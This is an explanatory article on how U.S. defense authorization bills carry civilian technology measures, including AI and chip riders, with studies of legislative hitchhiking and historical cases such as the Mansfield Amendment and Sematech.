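# How United States defense authorization bills shape civilian technology policy

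## What the annual defense bill is and how civilian measures enter it

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the U.S. Congress sets defense policy and authorizes spending on the armed forces. It covers the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs and some smaller defense activities. Congress has enacted one for every fiscal year since 1962, and the act for fiscal year 2026 (the FY2026 NDAA) was the 65th in a row. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, that act supported $900.6 billion in national defense funding, all but about $45 billion of it for the Department of Defense.

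The bill is known as "must-pass" because members of Congress expect it to pass every year. They therefore also attach measures to it that have little or no connection to the military. These measures, known as riders, have included laws on computing, space and artificial intelligence.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress deals with spending in two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program and may set a ceiling on its funding, while an appropriation supplies the money that an agency may spend. The NDAA is an authorization, so it supplies none of the money it mentions. The *Defense Primer* (2025), a short guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, states that the NDAA "does not provide budget authority".

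The operative words show the difference. An NDAA typically declares that funds "are hereby authorized to be appropriated". The draft defense spending bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared in November for fiscal year 2027 begins with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", and then gives amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, starting with $56,052,343,000 for Army pay. The two laws often cover the same item. The committee's summary of that spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, describes money for a 3.6 percent military pay raise as consistent with that year's NDAA. People often confuse the two. The policy group Center Forward wrote in *Defense Blueprint* (2024) that Congress passes the NDAA "to provide appropriations", then explained one paragraph later that the NDAA does not directly allocate funds.

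The link between authorization and appropriation is also looser in practice than in the textbook version. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019, wrote in the law journal article *The National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) that Congress rarely passes authorizations outside defense any more, and that it appropriated about $332 billion for fiscal year 2020 without one. A civilian program can therefore run for years on appropriations alone, while a newly authorized program can get no money.

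The Congressional Research Service calls the NDAA a fairly reliable guide to what appropriators will do for military programs. The same can't be assumed for civilian programs in the act, because a different appropriations subcommittee decides their funding in a different bill, and some authorized programs have gone unfunded.

### The path of a rider

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the NDAA. The rules of each chamber give them authority over "the common defense" and assign other subjects to other committees. The committee that normally writes and oversees law on a subject is called its committee of jurisdiction. Civilian research agencies, for example, mostly answer to the Science Committee in the House and the Commerce Committee in the Senate. Antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary committees, but in 2026 some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense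 bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Suppose a House member has a bill to create a program for testing AI systems at a civilian science agency, but the bill isn't advancing on its own. The member can try to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) at several stages.

Civilian measures can first enter the bill in the committee's own draft. Work begins around February, when the President sends Congress a budget request and the Defense Department sends packages of legislative proposals. Members and staff add ideas from hearings and from last year's unfinished business. Sometimes proposals come from a body that an earlier NDAA created. The FY2019 act established a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the House then put eighteen of its interim recommendations into the FY2021 bill, according to Thornberry. The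 subcommittees draft their portions and the chair drafts the rest, known as the chairman's mark.

Next comes markup, the meeting at which committee members debate the draft and vote on amendments. In the House, any amendment or existing draft text on another committee's subject needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill sent there for review. This requirement matters a lot for civilian measures. Without such letters, the defense bill might have to go to one committee after another, and any of them could delay it. Thornberry notes that the requirement rests on tradition and that members renew it by unanimous consent at the start of each markup.

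So the chair of the Science Committee must consent to the AI testing program, but a letter is enough. The committee does not have to hold a hearing or vote on the text, though it may have done so earlier, when the program was a separate bill. A chair who refuses to sign can keep the measure out at this stage.

House markup is long and open to the public. In 2026 it lasted 14 hours, as the Washington Examiner reported in *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). The time goes to a small share of the amendments. According to Thornberry, members submit 300 to 400, staff settle the wording beforehand, and the committee accepts the vast majority with little debate, so members argue over only 40 or 50.

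The Senate committee generally does this work behind closed doors because the discussion may touch on classified matters. It usually reports a bill that no senator has previously introduced. A civilian rider added in a closed session gets no public debate at that stage.

A member who has no waiver letter, or who does not sit on the Armed Services Committee, can still propose an amendment on the House floor. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider. Thornberry notes that the amendments filed with it include some that members could not offer in markup because of jurisdiction, so the letter is a requirement only in markup. Between the FY2016 and FY2021 bills, the number of floor amendments filed rose from 355 to 752, and the number the Rules Committee allowed rose from 135 to 407. Leaders group the uncontroversial ones, and the House approves them together, or "en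 bloc", with minimal debate. The House usually holds between ten and twenty recorded votes on amendments, so in a year like FY2021 about nineteen in twenty of the allowed amendments do not get a recorded vote of their own.

The Senate's equivalent is the manager's amendment, a package of agreed amendments that the bill's leaders offer. The Senate does most of this by unanimous consent, so a single objection can keep a measure out of the package. Ending debate on the bill may require the votes of 60 of the 100 senators.

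The House and Senate must then agree on one text. Traditionally they appoint a conference committee, drawn mainly from the two Armed Services committees. Staff compare the two bills, settle the minor differences and refer the serious ones to members. Each chamber may also appoint members of other committees to negotiate the provisions in their jurisdiction, which gives those committees another say. But in several recent years, including FY2022 and FY2023, leaders skipped the formal conference, negotiated privately and put the result into an unrelated bill already moving through Congress. In those years, the other committees depended on the Armed Services leaders to consult them.

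The two bills may also be at different stages. In October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared the Senate committee.

Members cannot amend a conference report, so they vote yes or no on the whole report. The FY2020 report had more than 1,100 pages of legislative text and another 600 of explanation. A member who dislikes the AI testing program has to weigh it against everything else in the bill, including military pay.

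Those pages of explanation, called the joint explanatory statement, record how the negotiators settled their differences and which provisions they dropped. They can also include what a second *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service calls "directive report language", which tells an official to do something by a certain date. This language has no legal force, but agency officials generally treat it as an order from Congress. The AI testing program could therefore become a binding section of law, be reduced to a request for a study, or be mentioned only as a provision the negotiators dropped.

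### The case for this route and the case against it

The best argument for using the defense bill is that few other bills pass. Thornberry writes that as other opportunities to legislate have shrunk, members have brought more amendments to the one bill they trust to become law. Even popular measures may depend on it. A bill to give federal survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers had 175 cosponsors in 2025, and it still went into the FY2026 NDAA, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

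Thornberry also thinks the bill makes members behave better. They will settle for part of what they want because there will be another bill next year, and nobody wants to be the person who ends the streak of passing one annually. He is not a neutral source, since the FY2021 act is named after him, but the vote counts he cites are accurate and lopsided. In July 2020 the House passed its version 295 to 125, with 108 Republicans and 187 Democrats in favor, and the Senate passed its own 86 to 14.

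They are also from 2020. Although the bill is called "must-pass", its passage is not guaranteed, and its bipartisan support can weaken. In July 2026 the House passed its FY2027 bill by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The same month, Senate Democrats stopped the Senate from taking up the bill in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). On December 3 the bill was still unfinished. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that it could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", meaning a stopgap spending package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The defense bill, which usually carries unrelated measures, might therefore be attached to another bill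 itself.

The first objection to using the defense bill to pass civilian measures is that it attracts unrelated provisions, and Thornberry makes this criticism too. "Entire bills are bolted on to the NDAA", he complains, though such additions were rare a few years earlier. He says some concern national security, like the annual bill for the intelligence agencies, but others, like paid parental leave for all federal employees, do not. He worries that these additions burden the bill. Much of the Republican opposition in the House in 2020 came from additions such as wilderness protections in the western states. That December, President Trump vetoed the FY2021 act, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto, but the dispute over internet law had delayed the defense bill.

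The other complaint, which seems more serious for technology policy, is that civilian riders get too little scrutiny. Thornberry praises the NDAA for its months of hearings, open markup and many contributors. A military provision usually gets that treatment, but a civilian rider may miss most of it, because the committee holding the hearings doesn't specialize in the subject and because riders are easiest to add where debate is shortest. His defense of the process is convincing for ships and pay scales, but it applies to an AI testing program only if the Science Committee has already examined it.

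### Does the security label change the politics?

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), predicts roughly this kind of trouble. They treat "security" as something people do with words. A political leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a way of life. If the relevant audience accepts this, the leader gains room to break the normal rules, for instance by acting in secret or cutting debate short. The three scholars generally regard this as a failure of ordinary politics and would rather see issues return to it. The main criticism is that the theory is vague about the audience. "The Three Faces of Securitization" (Thierry Balzacq, 2005) argues that success depends heavily on who is listening and in what circumstances, which the original account underplays.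 Other critics, including Didier Bigo, point out that much security policy comes from officials' daily routines, without a dramatic declaration or an emergency.

That second objection fits the NDAA fairly well, since the bill passes routinely every year. The firefighters' benefits went into it without anyone needing to present cancer as a foreign threat. A subject's inclusion in the defense bill therefore does not show that Congress has securitized it. Showing that would require evidence that sponsors presented the measure as protection against foreign rivals or threats to the nation, that this security framing persuaded somebody, and that the measure then got exceptional treatment.

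### Where the bill could change a measure

The defense bill could affect a civilian technology measure at five points. One is the selection of which measures get in. A measure that has some link to defense and offends nobody gets in more easily than one that a single committee chair dislikes. Another is wording. A sponsor may add a sentence about China to make the measure seem to belong in the bill, or negotiators may narrow a duty until every objector is satisfied.

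The program must also be assigned to an agency, and its reports to a committee. The AI testing program could go to a civilian science agency or to the Pentagon, and its reports could go to the Science Committee or to Armed Services. Funding is decided separately, because the people who authorize the program do not fund it. After the bill passes, somebody has to check whether the agency did what the law required, but the committee that wrote the text may have little interest in a civilian program by then.

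It is hard to tell whether the defense bill made a difference at any of these points. Suppose the AI testing program becomes law inside the NDAA, with two new sentences about competition with China. If the original bill would have passed on its own that year, the NDAA added only those two sentences. If it would have died in committee, the NDAA was responsible for the entire program, and the two sentences may have been needed to get it passed. The statute would be identical in both cases, and no one can observe what would have happened without the NDAA.

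Comparing riders in general with laws that passed alone does not solve this problem, since leaders choose which measures become riders. If 18 of 20 riders mentioned foreign rivals and only 5 of 20 stand-alone laws did, the defense bill might have caused the difference, or measures about foreign rivals might just be the ones people try to put in a defense bill.

It is more useful to compare a rider with its earlier stand-alone version, or to check whether measures that negotiators dropped at the last minute passed some other way. Both comparisons have flaws. A sponsor who plans on using the NDAA from the start may include the sentences about China in the first draft, so the two versions match and the comparison doesn't show the bill's influence. And negotiators usually drop a measure because somebody objected to it, which would have hurt its chances anywhere.

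## Counts of what gets into the bill and what is dropped

Political scientists have tried to measure how much law Congress passes inside other bills, and they have found that it is a lot. Most of their studies cover Congress as a whole, so the results only partly describe the NDAA. The studies also mostly count the measures that passed and include much less information about the ones that negotiators dropped.

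### How much law passes inside other bills

Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, counted omnibus bills, which bundle measures on many subjects. He began with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, chosen mainly by how much coverage they got in Congressional Quarterly's yearbook. He classed a bill as omnibus if its word count was more than one standard deviation above the average and it covered at least three of 19 broad policy areas or ten of 224 narrower ones. About a fifth of the bills (242) qualified, and they contained another 40 major bills. Evans (2002), in a review of the book also titled *Hitching a Ride*, puts the omnibus share at roughly 25 percent in recent decades.

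Nearly all of the omnibus bills Krutz studied became law, while most ordinary bills fail. He concludes that the important decision is which measures leaders attach. Each package has a popular or necessary core, and members argue about the core while paying little attention to the attachments. When someone asked Senator Robert Byrd what was in a 1998 spending package, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." A measure that would fail on its own can pass as part of such a package.

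Krutz's main count treats a package as one item, however many riders it carries. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, instead counted hitchhikers, their term for complete bills that become law as insertions in other bills, over two decades of lawmaking. Their LegBranch article, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of all bills that become law do so as hitchhikers. More Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. Including hitchhikers doubles the number of members of Congress with at least one success, and the additional members are more often in the minority party.

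Half is probably an underestimate, because the study excludes bills that Congress enacted only in part and bills that returned in a later Congress. The study also combines every kind of host bill, so it doesn't show what share of these bills passed as part of the NDAA.

*Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman 2025) reports that the FY2024 NDAA was the most common host for hitchhikers, bills enacted as part of other laws, in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in those two years. None became law alone, but Congress put most of the text of 11 of them into other laws, several into that NDAA. (A table in the same report gives 12.) Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority, also had no stand-alone laws but got ten bills into other laws.

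Some of these measures might have passed without the host bill, because their sponsors are good at passing bills. Volden and Wiseman also found that the members who place the most riders tend to be those who passed the most stand-alone bills in the previous Congress.

### Tracing a provision by its wording

All the studies of hitchhikers depend on software that finds the same text in two bills, so how the software works determines which changes the researchers can see.

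In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) borrowed a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They divided every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009 and 2010 into 119,704 sections. Comparing all the sections with each other would have meant 7.2 billion pairs, so they kept only the 1.6 million pairs that shared several ten-word sequences.

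For each pair, the program starts from a shared sequence and works outward one character at a time. A matching character adds 2 points and a mismatch subtracts 1. Where one text has words that the other lacks, the program subtracts 5 points for the start of the gap and half a point for each character in it. To find the score that indicates a shared policy idea, the researchers and an assistant judged 3,400 matched passages by hand. They set the threshold at 1,046 points, which two texts reach with 523 identical characters in a row, or roughly 90 words.

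In tests, this procedure found 97 percent of the real matches, but only 65 percent of the passages it flagged were real matches. Most of the false ones were boilerplate, such as standard clauses that require a report or set up a commission. The researchers then improved the filter that removes such clauses. Removing them is sensible in a study of health care law, but it could exclude a lot of technology policy in the NDAA, where a report or a commission is often the entire provision. A filter like this might well discard the section that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

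The main test case was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204 bills, though every Republican in Congress opposed the act. Across the whole Congress, the researchers found 2,474 shared ideas. The Affordable Care Act had the most, followed by the Dodd-Frank financial reform and then two NDAAs.

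The NDAAs might have ranked higher if the count had included public lands, a common subject of riders. The researchers left that subject out because their program could not tell land-transfer bills apart. In December 2014, NPR Illinois (2014) reported that the defense bill would designate nearly 250,000 acres of wilderness and create or expand more than a dozen national parks.

Text matching is good at showing that a provision existed before it entered the NDAA, but not at showing how the NDAA changed it. Suppose the section that creates the AI testing program is 2,000 characters long, and its sponsor adds 300 characters about competition with China when it goes into the defense bill. The shared text adds 4,000 points to the score and the insertion subtracts 155. The total, 3,845, is far above the threshold, so the software correctly matches the two versions, but the score doesn't show that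 the new sentences might be what got the measure into the bill. Changing "shall" to "may" lowers the score by only a few points, though it turns a duty into an option, so somebody still has to read both versions.

Other methods miss different provisions. Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, compared sections of House bills from 1989 to 2015, including across Congresses, so their method can catch riders that take several years to pass. They found 17,013 cases of reuse, though many were in bills that never became law. Their measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of distinct words that two sections share by the number in both combined, ignoring word order. They treat anything above 0.35 as a probable match. If negotiators fold a rider of 100 distinct words into a section that then totals 400, the score is 100/400, or 0.25, and the rider isn't counted. The Center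 for Effective Lawmaking, which Volden and Wiseman direct, uses a version of this measure that compares five-word sequences and adjusts for the length of the bill.

All these methods need an earlier bill to match, so they can't trace text that the Pentagon, a commission or committee staff wrote directly for the NDAA, and they are likely to miss an idea that somebody redrafted from scratch. They also don't show who copied whom. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that a bill that later became law may have influenced the other bills. This is a problem for the NDAA because its draft text is public for months. A member could copy a provision from the draft, introduce it as a separate bill, and later look like its author.

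### Why counts of AI provisions disagree

Reading the provisions one by one avoids some of these problems but creates others, such as how to count a provision that appears in both chambers' bills. A tracker for the FY2024 bill from CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, lists 115 provisions on emerging technology: 59 only in the House bill, 50 only in the Senate bill, and six in both. Adding the House's 65 provisions to the Senate's 56 would give 121, because the six shared provisions would be counted twice.

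The number of AI provisions is even less stable. CSET sorts its list into categories such as AI, cyber and biotechnology, and gives each provision a short summary. The same 115 entries produce at least four answers:

| Counting rule | AI provisions |
|---|---|
| CSET puts it in the "AI" category | 10 |
| The title or summary mentions AI | 18 |
| Either of the above | 20 |
| Either of the above, or the "autonomy" category | 23 |

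The first two rules don't select the same provisions. CSET's AI category includes a provision for a course on digital forgery for military media staff, though neither the provision's title nor its summary mentions AI. A program that pays people to find security flaws in AI models is in a different category, which covers the Pentagon's digital and AI office.

If one organization counted 10 AI provisions in one year's bill and another counted 20 in the next year's, the apparent doubling could come entirely from different counting rules. A yearly series is only useful if the same people apply the same rule at the same stage of the bill. Even then, a count gives every item equal weight. CSET's list includes both a State Department fund with $150 million authorized over five years and a "sense of Congress" provision praising an Army AI center.

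### What became of the FY2024 list

CSET made its list before the House and Senate negotiated, so it shows what the negotiators could choose from. Six of the 115 provisions were in both bills. The other 109 had the backing of at most one chamber, so negotiators could have dropped any of them without overruling both chambers.

At least five of the ten in the AI category are in the enacted law. They are a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content, an update of the Pentagon's AI strategies, the course on digital forgery, a chief AI officer for the State Department, and AI policies for the intelligence agencies. Volden and Wiseman's list of successful hitchhikers includes a Digital Defense Content Provenance Act by Senator Gary Peters, which seems to confirm that the course was enacted.

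CSET marks nine provisions as non-defense, five from the annual State Department bill and four from the annual intelligence bill. At least four became law: the State Department's AI officer, its program on digital connectivity and cybersecurity abroad, the $150 million fund for that program, and the intelligence agencies' AI policies. Congress attached both annual bills to the NDAA, which gave these provisions an advantage over a lone civilian rider because the committees of jurisdiction had written the bills and wanted them to pass.

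Some civilian measures fall outside the non-defense label, and several of those fared worse. Senators voted 91 to 7 to add an amendment requiring the government to review foreign purchases of American agricultural businesses on national security grounds, but negotiators dropped it. They also dropped a Senate provision to speed up environmental permits for subsidized chip factories, which became law separately in October 2024 as the Building Chips in America Act.

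The permitting measure is a rare example of what happens without the NDAA, as chip factories still got their relief about ten months later. A House provision to stop federal agencies from buying from certain Chinese biotechnology companies took longer. Negotiators left it out of the FY2024 act, a successor called the BIOSECURE Act did not make it into the FY2025 act, and Congress enacted a version in the FY2026 act. The NDAA seems to have been necessary for that measure, or at least nothing else worked in two years of trying.

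These are the better-known items on the list, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating the survival rate of all 115. But they show that dropped measures are often only delayed. A count limited to one year's bill would list all three as failures.

### Preemption and chip sales in the FY2026 bill

The most contested AI riders so far came up in late 2025. By December, lobbyists for many industries were trying to get measures into the FY2026 bill, and AI policy was at the center of the fight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). "The NDAA is the last train leaving the station in 2025," said Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress.

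One proposed addition to the NDAA was preemption of state AI laws, meaning a federal law that would override them. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the NDAA instead. President Trump supported them and argued that China would catch up in AI if every state wrote its own rules. But governors and legislators of both parties objected, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that leaders would look for another place for it. The final text didn't include it. A few days later Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't override those laws by itself, as preemption would have.

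The other was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The act had sponsors from both parties and got further than preemption did, passing the Senate in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the White House both lobbied against it. Negotiators left it out of the final bill in the same week that Trump announced Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China.

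The two measures failed for related reasons. Each had powerful supporters, but each also had opponents who could hold up the whole bill, and leaders who want the NDAA to pass by Christmas have little reason to keep a fight like that in it. Krutz's theory explains this quite well. He argues that controversial measures survive in a large package because few people notice them, and these two were widely known.

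Casas and colleagues suggest that hitchhikers are probably judged more on their merits because the parties are not fighting over them. Krutz's less favorable view of low visibility seems at least as likely, since an unnoticed measure may also escape the attention of people with good reasons to oppose it. Either way, the NDAA is a better route for a measure that few people want to stop than for one that is being argued over nationally.

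### The FY2027 bill

Members had until June 18, 2026, to submit House floor amendments to the FY2027 bill, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson then tried and failed to merge the bill with the SAVE America Act, a disputed elections bill that Trump wanted. The House left for its July 4 recess without passing either, according to FXBG Advance's *When a Defense Spending Bill Hit the Sausage Grinder, It Wasn’t Pretty*.

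The House Rules Committee allowed one hour of general debate on the NDAA in a resolution that also covered five other measures, including the congressional budget and a stopgap spending bill. The House narrowly passed its version in July, but the NDAA was still unfinished on December 3.

Three bills on AI chips entered the Senate's package for FY2027. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way of verifying their location. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines as tightly as the United States does. None had become law through the package at that point. The GAIN AI Act got roughly as far as the Senate's package a year earlier.

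Opponents of such additions want a "clean" defense bill, meaning one without unrelated riders. The principle has some merit, especially in a year when the bill may need to fit into a spending package, but it is a rather weak argument against the chip bills. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far reaching amendments* (2022) reports that the additions the House adopted for FY2023 include provisions on rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon. Limits on what China's military can buy belong in a defense bill much more than any of those do. Congress has never applied the clean-bill rule consistently, so in practice negotiators mostly use it to justify dropping provisions they already wanted to drop.

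In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft that sought preemption outside the defense bill. Both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology law in the House. The draft gives critics in the states a text to respond to and a committee that knows the subject. But Congress does not have to vote on it by the end of the year, and that deadline was what attracted supporters of preemption to the NDAA.

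### Do security measures survive better?

Some evidence supports the view, often held by people who work on technology policy, that a measure does better in the NDAA if its sponsor presents it as a matter of national security. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, got twelve bills into other laws in 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them about the armed forces or national security, according to Volden and Wiseman. By contrast, only one of his seven stand-alone laws was about national defense. Three of the six provisions that both chambers included in their FY2024 bills restricted American funding for research linked to China or called for an investigation of such funding.

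Cornyn's record shows that security measures often pass as part of defense bills, but not that they are more likely than other measures to stay in a bill once added. Testing that would require knowing how many measures of each kind members tried to add and how many the negotiators kept, but Volden and Wiseman count only the measures that succeeded.

The fights over individual measures suggest that a security argument helps a measure get into one chamber's bill, as it did for the GAIN AI Act and the review of agricultural purchases. In the final negotiations, it seems to offer little protection against a determined opponent. Both measures concerned foreign rivals and had support from both parties, but neither made it into the final text. Preemption also came with a warning about China, but it never reached a floor vote in the NDAA. The wilderness areas and national parks of 2014 became law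 without a security argument.

The FY2026 act included new limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies, although negotiators had dropped an earlier Senate proposal on the subject from the FY2024 bill. Chip controls could also pass in a later year, as the biotechnology restrictions did. The opposition to the investment and biotechnology measures was mostly what changed between the first attempt and the last, since China was as much of a rival in 2023 as in 2025. For the three chip bills now in the Senate's package, the White House's position probably matters more than how often their text mentions China.

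## Case histories from computing, 1969 to the 1990s

The best evidence of what defense bill provisions did after becoming law comes from older measures, because auditors, economists and historians have had decades to study them. Between 1969 and 1992 Congress used defense authorization acts to restrict military spending on science, exempt some military computers from civilian purchasing rules, subsidize the chip industry, create a think tank for the White House and help defense contractors find commercial customers. In 1991 it also passed a large computing law as a separate bill, which can be compared with these measures.

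### The Mansfield Amendment

In the late 1960s the Defense Department funded a great deal of university science, and the Vietnam War had made that funding controversial. Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, wanted to reduce the military's influence on academic research. According to *Physics Today*, he said the department had spent $400 million in a year on work unrelated to its mission. Defense officials replied that the figure was their total for relatively basic research, and that much of that research had current or potential military uses.

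Congress enacted Senator Mike Mansfield's measure as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the military authorization act for fiscal year 1970. The annual bill did not yet have its present name. The one-sentence section barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

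The strict version lasted one year. In May 1970 the House voted to drop it, after its Armed Services Committee called it "fraught with danger" for research that the military would need five to ten years later, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). Mansfield and his allies wanted to keep it. Congress weakened the rule in the FY1971 act, *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" in the judgment of the Secretary of Defense.

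The next section of that act expressed the "sense of the Congress" that the government should support more basic science and provide a larger share of that support through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for research grants. Such a statement is an opinion and provides no money.

Only the amendment's strict test was short-lived, though historians tend to describe the whole amendment that way. The 1969 rule covered money from a single act, while the 1970 rule covered money from "this or any other Act". Congress later moved it into the permanent code of military law, according to the notes in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). A later wording, also published by Justia, requires only that a project be "of potential interest" to the department, which excludes very few projects.

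### How the Pentagon applied it

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out what the department had done. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. The Navy disqualified 219 and the Air Force 151, which leaves 64 for the Army.

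Only 220 of the 434 projects were using FY1970 money. They had $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the $379 million available for research that year. This figure somewhat understates the loss, because projects received money year by year. The 72 Air Force projects in this group cost $3.9 million in FY1970, but they had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more.

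Nobody told the reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant. An official in the Pentagon's research office told GAO that there should be no specific criteria, so decisions depended on the reviewer. In general physics, the Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official then reinstated 73 of them. The Navy dropped a 14-year-old study on preventing tooth decay because most sailors don't stay in the Navy for long. The Air Force disqualified a study of swans in the Chesapeake Bay, although it was part of the service's research on collisions between birds and aircraft.

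The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency that supported most academic computing, disqualified none of its projects. GAO questioned several of them, including a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioral scientists. GAO thought this work might belong to NSF, because Congress had directed NSF in 1968 to support computing methods for research. ARPA kept the project by describing its military relevance in writing.

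### What it did to computing and AI research

The amendment therefore had almost no immediate effect on ARPA's computing work. Historians nevertheless think it played a large part in what happened to the agency over the next decade.

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, gives the fullest account. It acknowledges that some program managers simply rewrote their project descriptions, but argues that the amendment and the mood behind it shortened the time government was willing to wait for results. ARPA's computing office had at first classed all its work as basic research. By the early 1970s, more than half its budget was for "exploratory development", a more applied category that also accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. Much of the basic research moved to NSF.

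The pressure increased under George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, after "Defense" was added to its name in 1972 to make it DARPA. One program manager remembered having to produce "stuff that looked like it had a short applications horizon". Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* is harsher, saying the amendment damaged the agency even after Congress softened it. By custom, J.C.R. Licklider, who had founded the computing office, would have chosen his successor there. Heilmeier chose a colonel instead, and the office turned back from interactive computing toward military command and control.

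There are good reasons to doubt that section 203 caused all this. ARPA's director told the House Armed Services Committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to push the agency toward military work, well before Mansfield's measure. The computing office also already had military purposes. The historian Arthur Norberg (1997) writes in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* that the office chose its programs to solve problems in command and control.

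Money was also short because of the war. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's research chief, told Physics Today that his budget was falling by far more than the value of the projects that might fail the test. For the Air Force, at least, the amendment determined where cuts fell more than how large they were. The Air Force used section 203 "primarily to establish which programs should be affected", and it sometimes applied the test to money from earlier years, which the law did not require.

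The Nixon administration asked for a larger NSF budget for FY1971, partly to fund good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped. But according to the National Research Council, the administration also curtailed NSF's work on computer networks, which it thought private business should build, and pressed NSF to fund research on specific national problems. Section 203 did not apply to NSF, so this pressure for practical results must have had another source. The move to civilian funding was incomplete. From 1976 to 1995, the Defense Department still provided about 60 percent of federal money for computer science research, while NSF provided about 20 percent, according to the National Academies.

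AI depended on military money more than most fields did. From the 1960s through the 1990s DARPA supplied the bulk of the nation's support for it, and the National Research Council describes a shift from fundamental research at a few favored centers to applied work tied to military uses. People often speak of an "AI winter" in the mid-1970s, when money and confidence supposedly collapsed. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent body. Haigh allows that the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon may have suffered. (He dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, four years after Congress enacted it.)

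Membership is a weak measure of research, since joining a society costs little and running a laboratory costs a lot. Still, the membership figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Some of the applied work also turned out well. As a DARPA program manager, Robert Kahn, who liked the new climate more than most of his colleagues did, developed the internet's basic protocols with Vinton Cerf. In 1978 he started a chip-design program with open publication and only indirect links to defense. Research from that program led to Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics. By then the "potential relationship" test was plainly no obstacle to research with mostly civilian results.

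The amendment probably strengthened a change that was already under way. It also gave officials a respectable reason to end projects they no longer wanted to pay for.

### Sematech

Congress had earlier tried to keep military money away from civilian research, but by the 1980s members wanted to use it to rescue the civilian chip industry. Japanese companies had taken much of the market for memory chips, and the American share of the world market for chipmaking equipment fell from 75 to 40 percent over the decade, according to the National Research Council.

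In 1984 Congress passed an ordinary law, the National Cooperative Research Act, that relaxed antitrust rules so that competitors could do research together. In 1987 fourteen American chip companies formed Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", to improve their production methods, and Congress subsidized it through the defense bill. The same year the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that the industry's decline might threaten national security. According to Flamm and Wang in *SEMATECH Revisited*, the board's report played an important part in the decision to have the Defense Department pay half of Sematech's cost.

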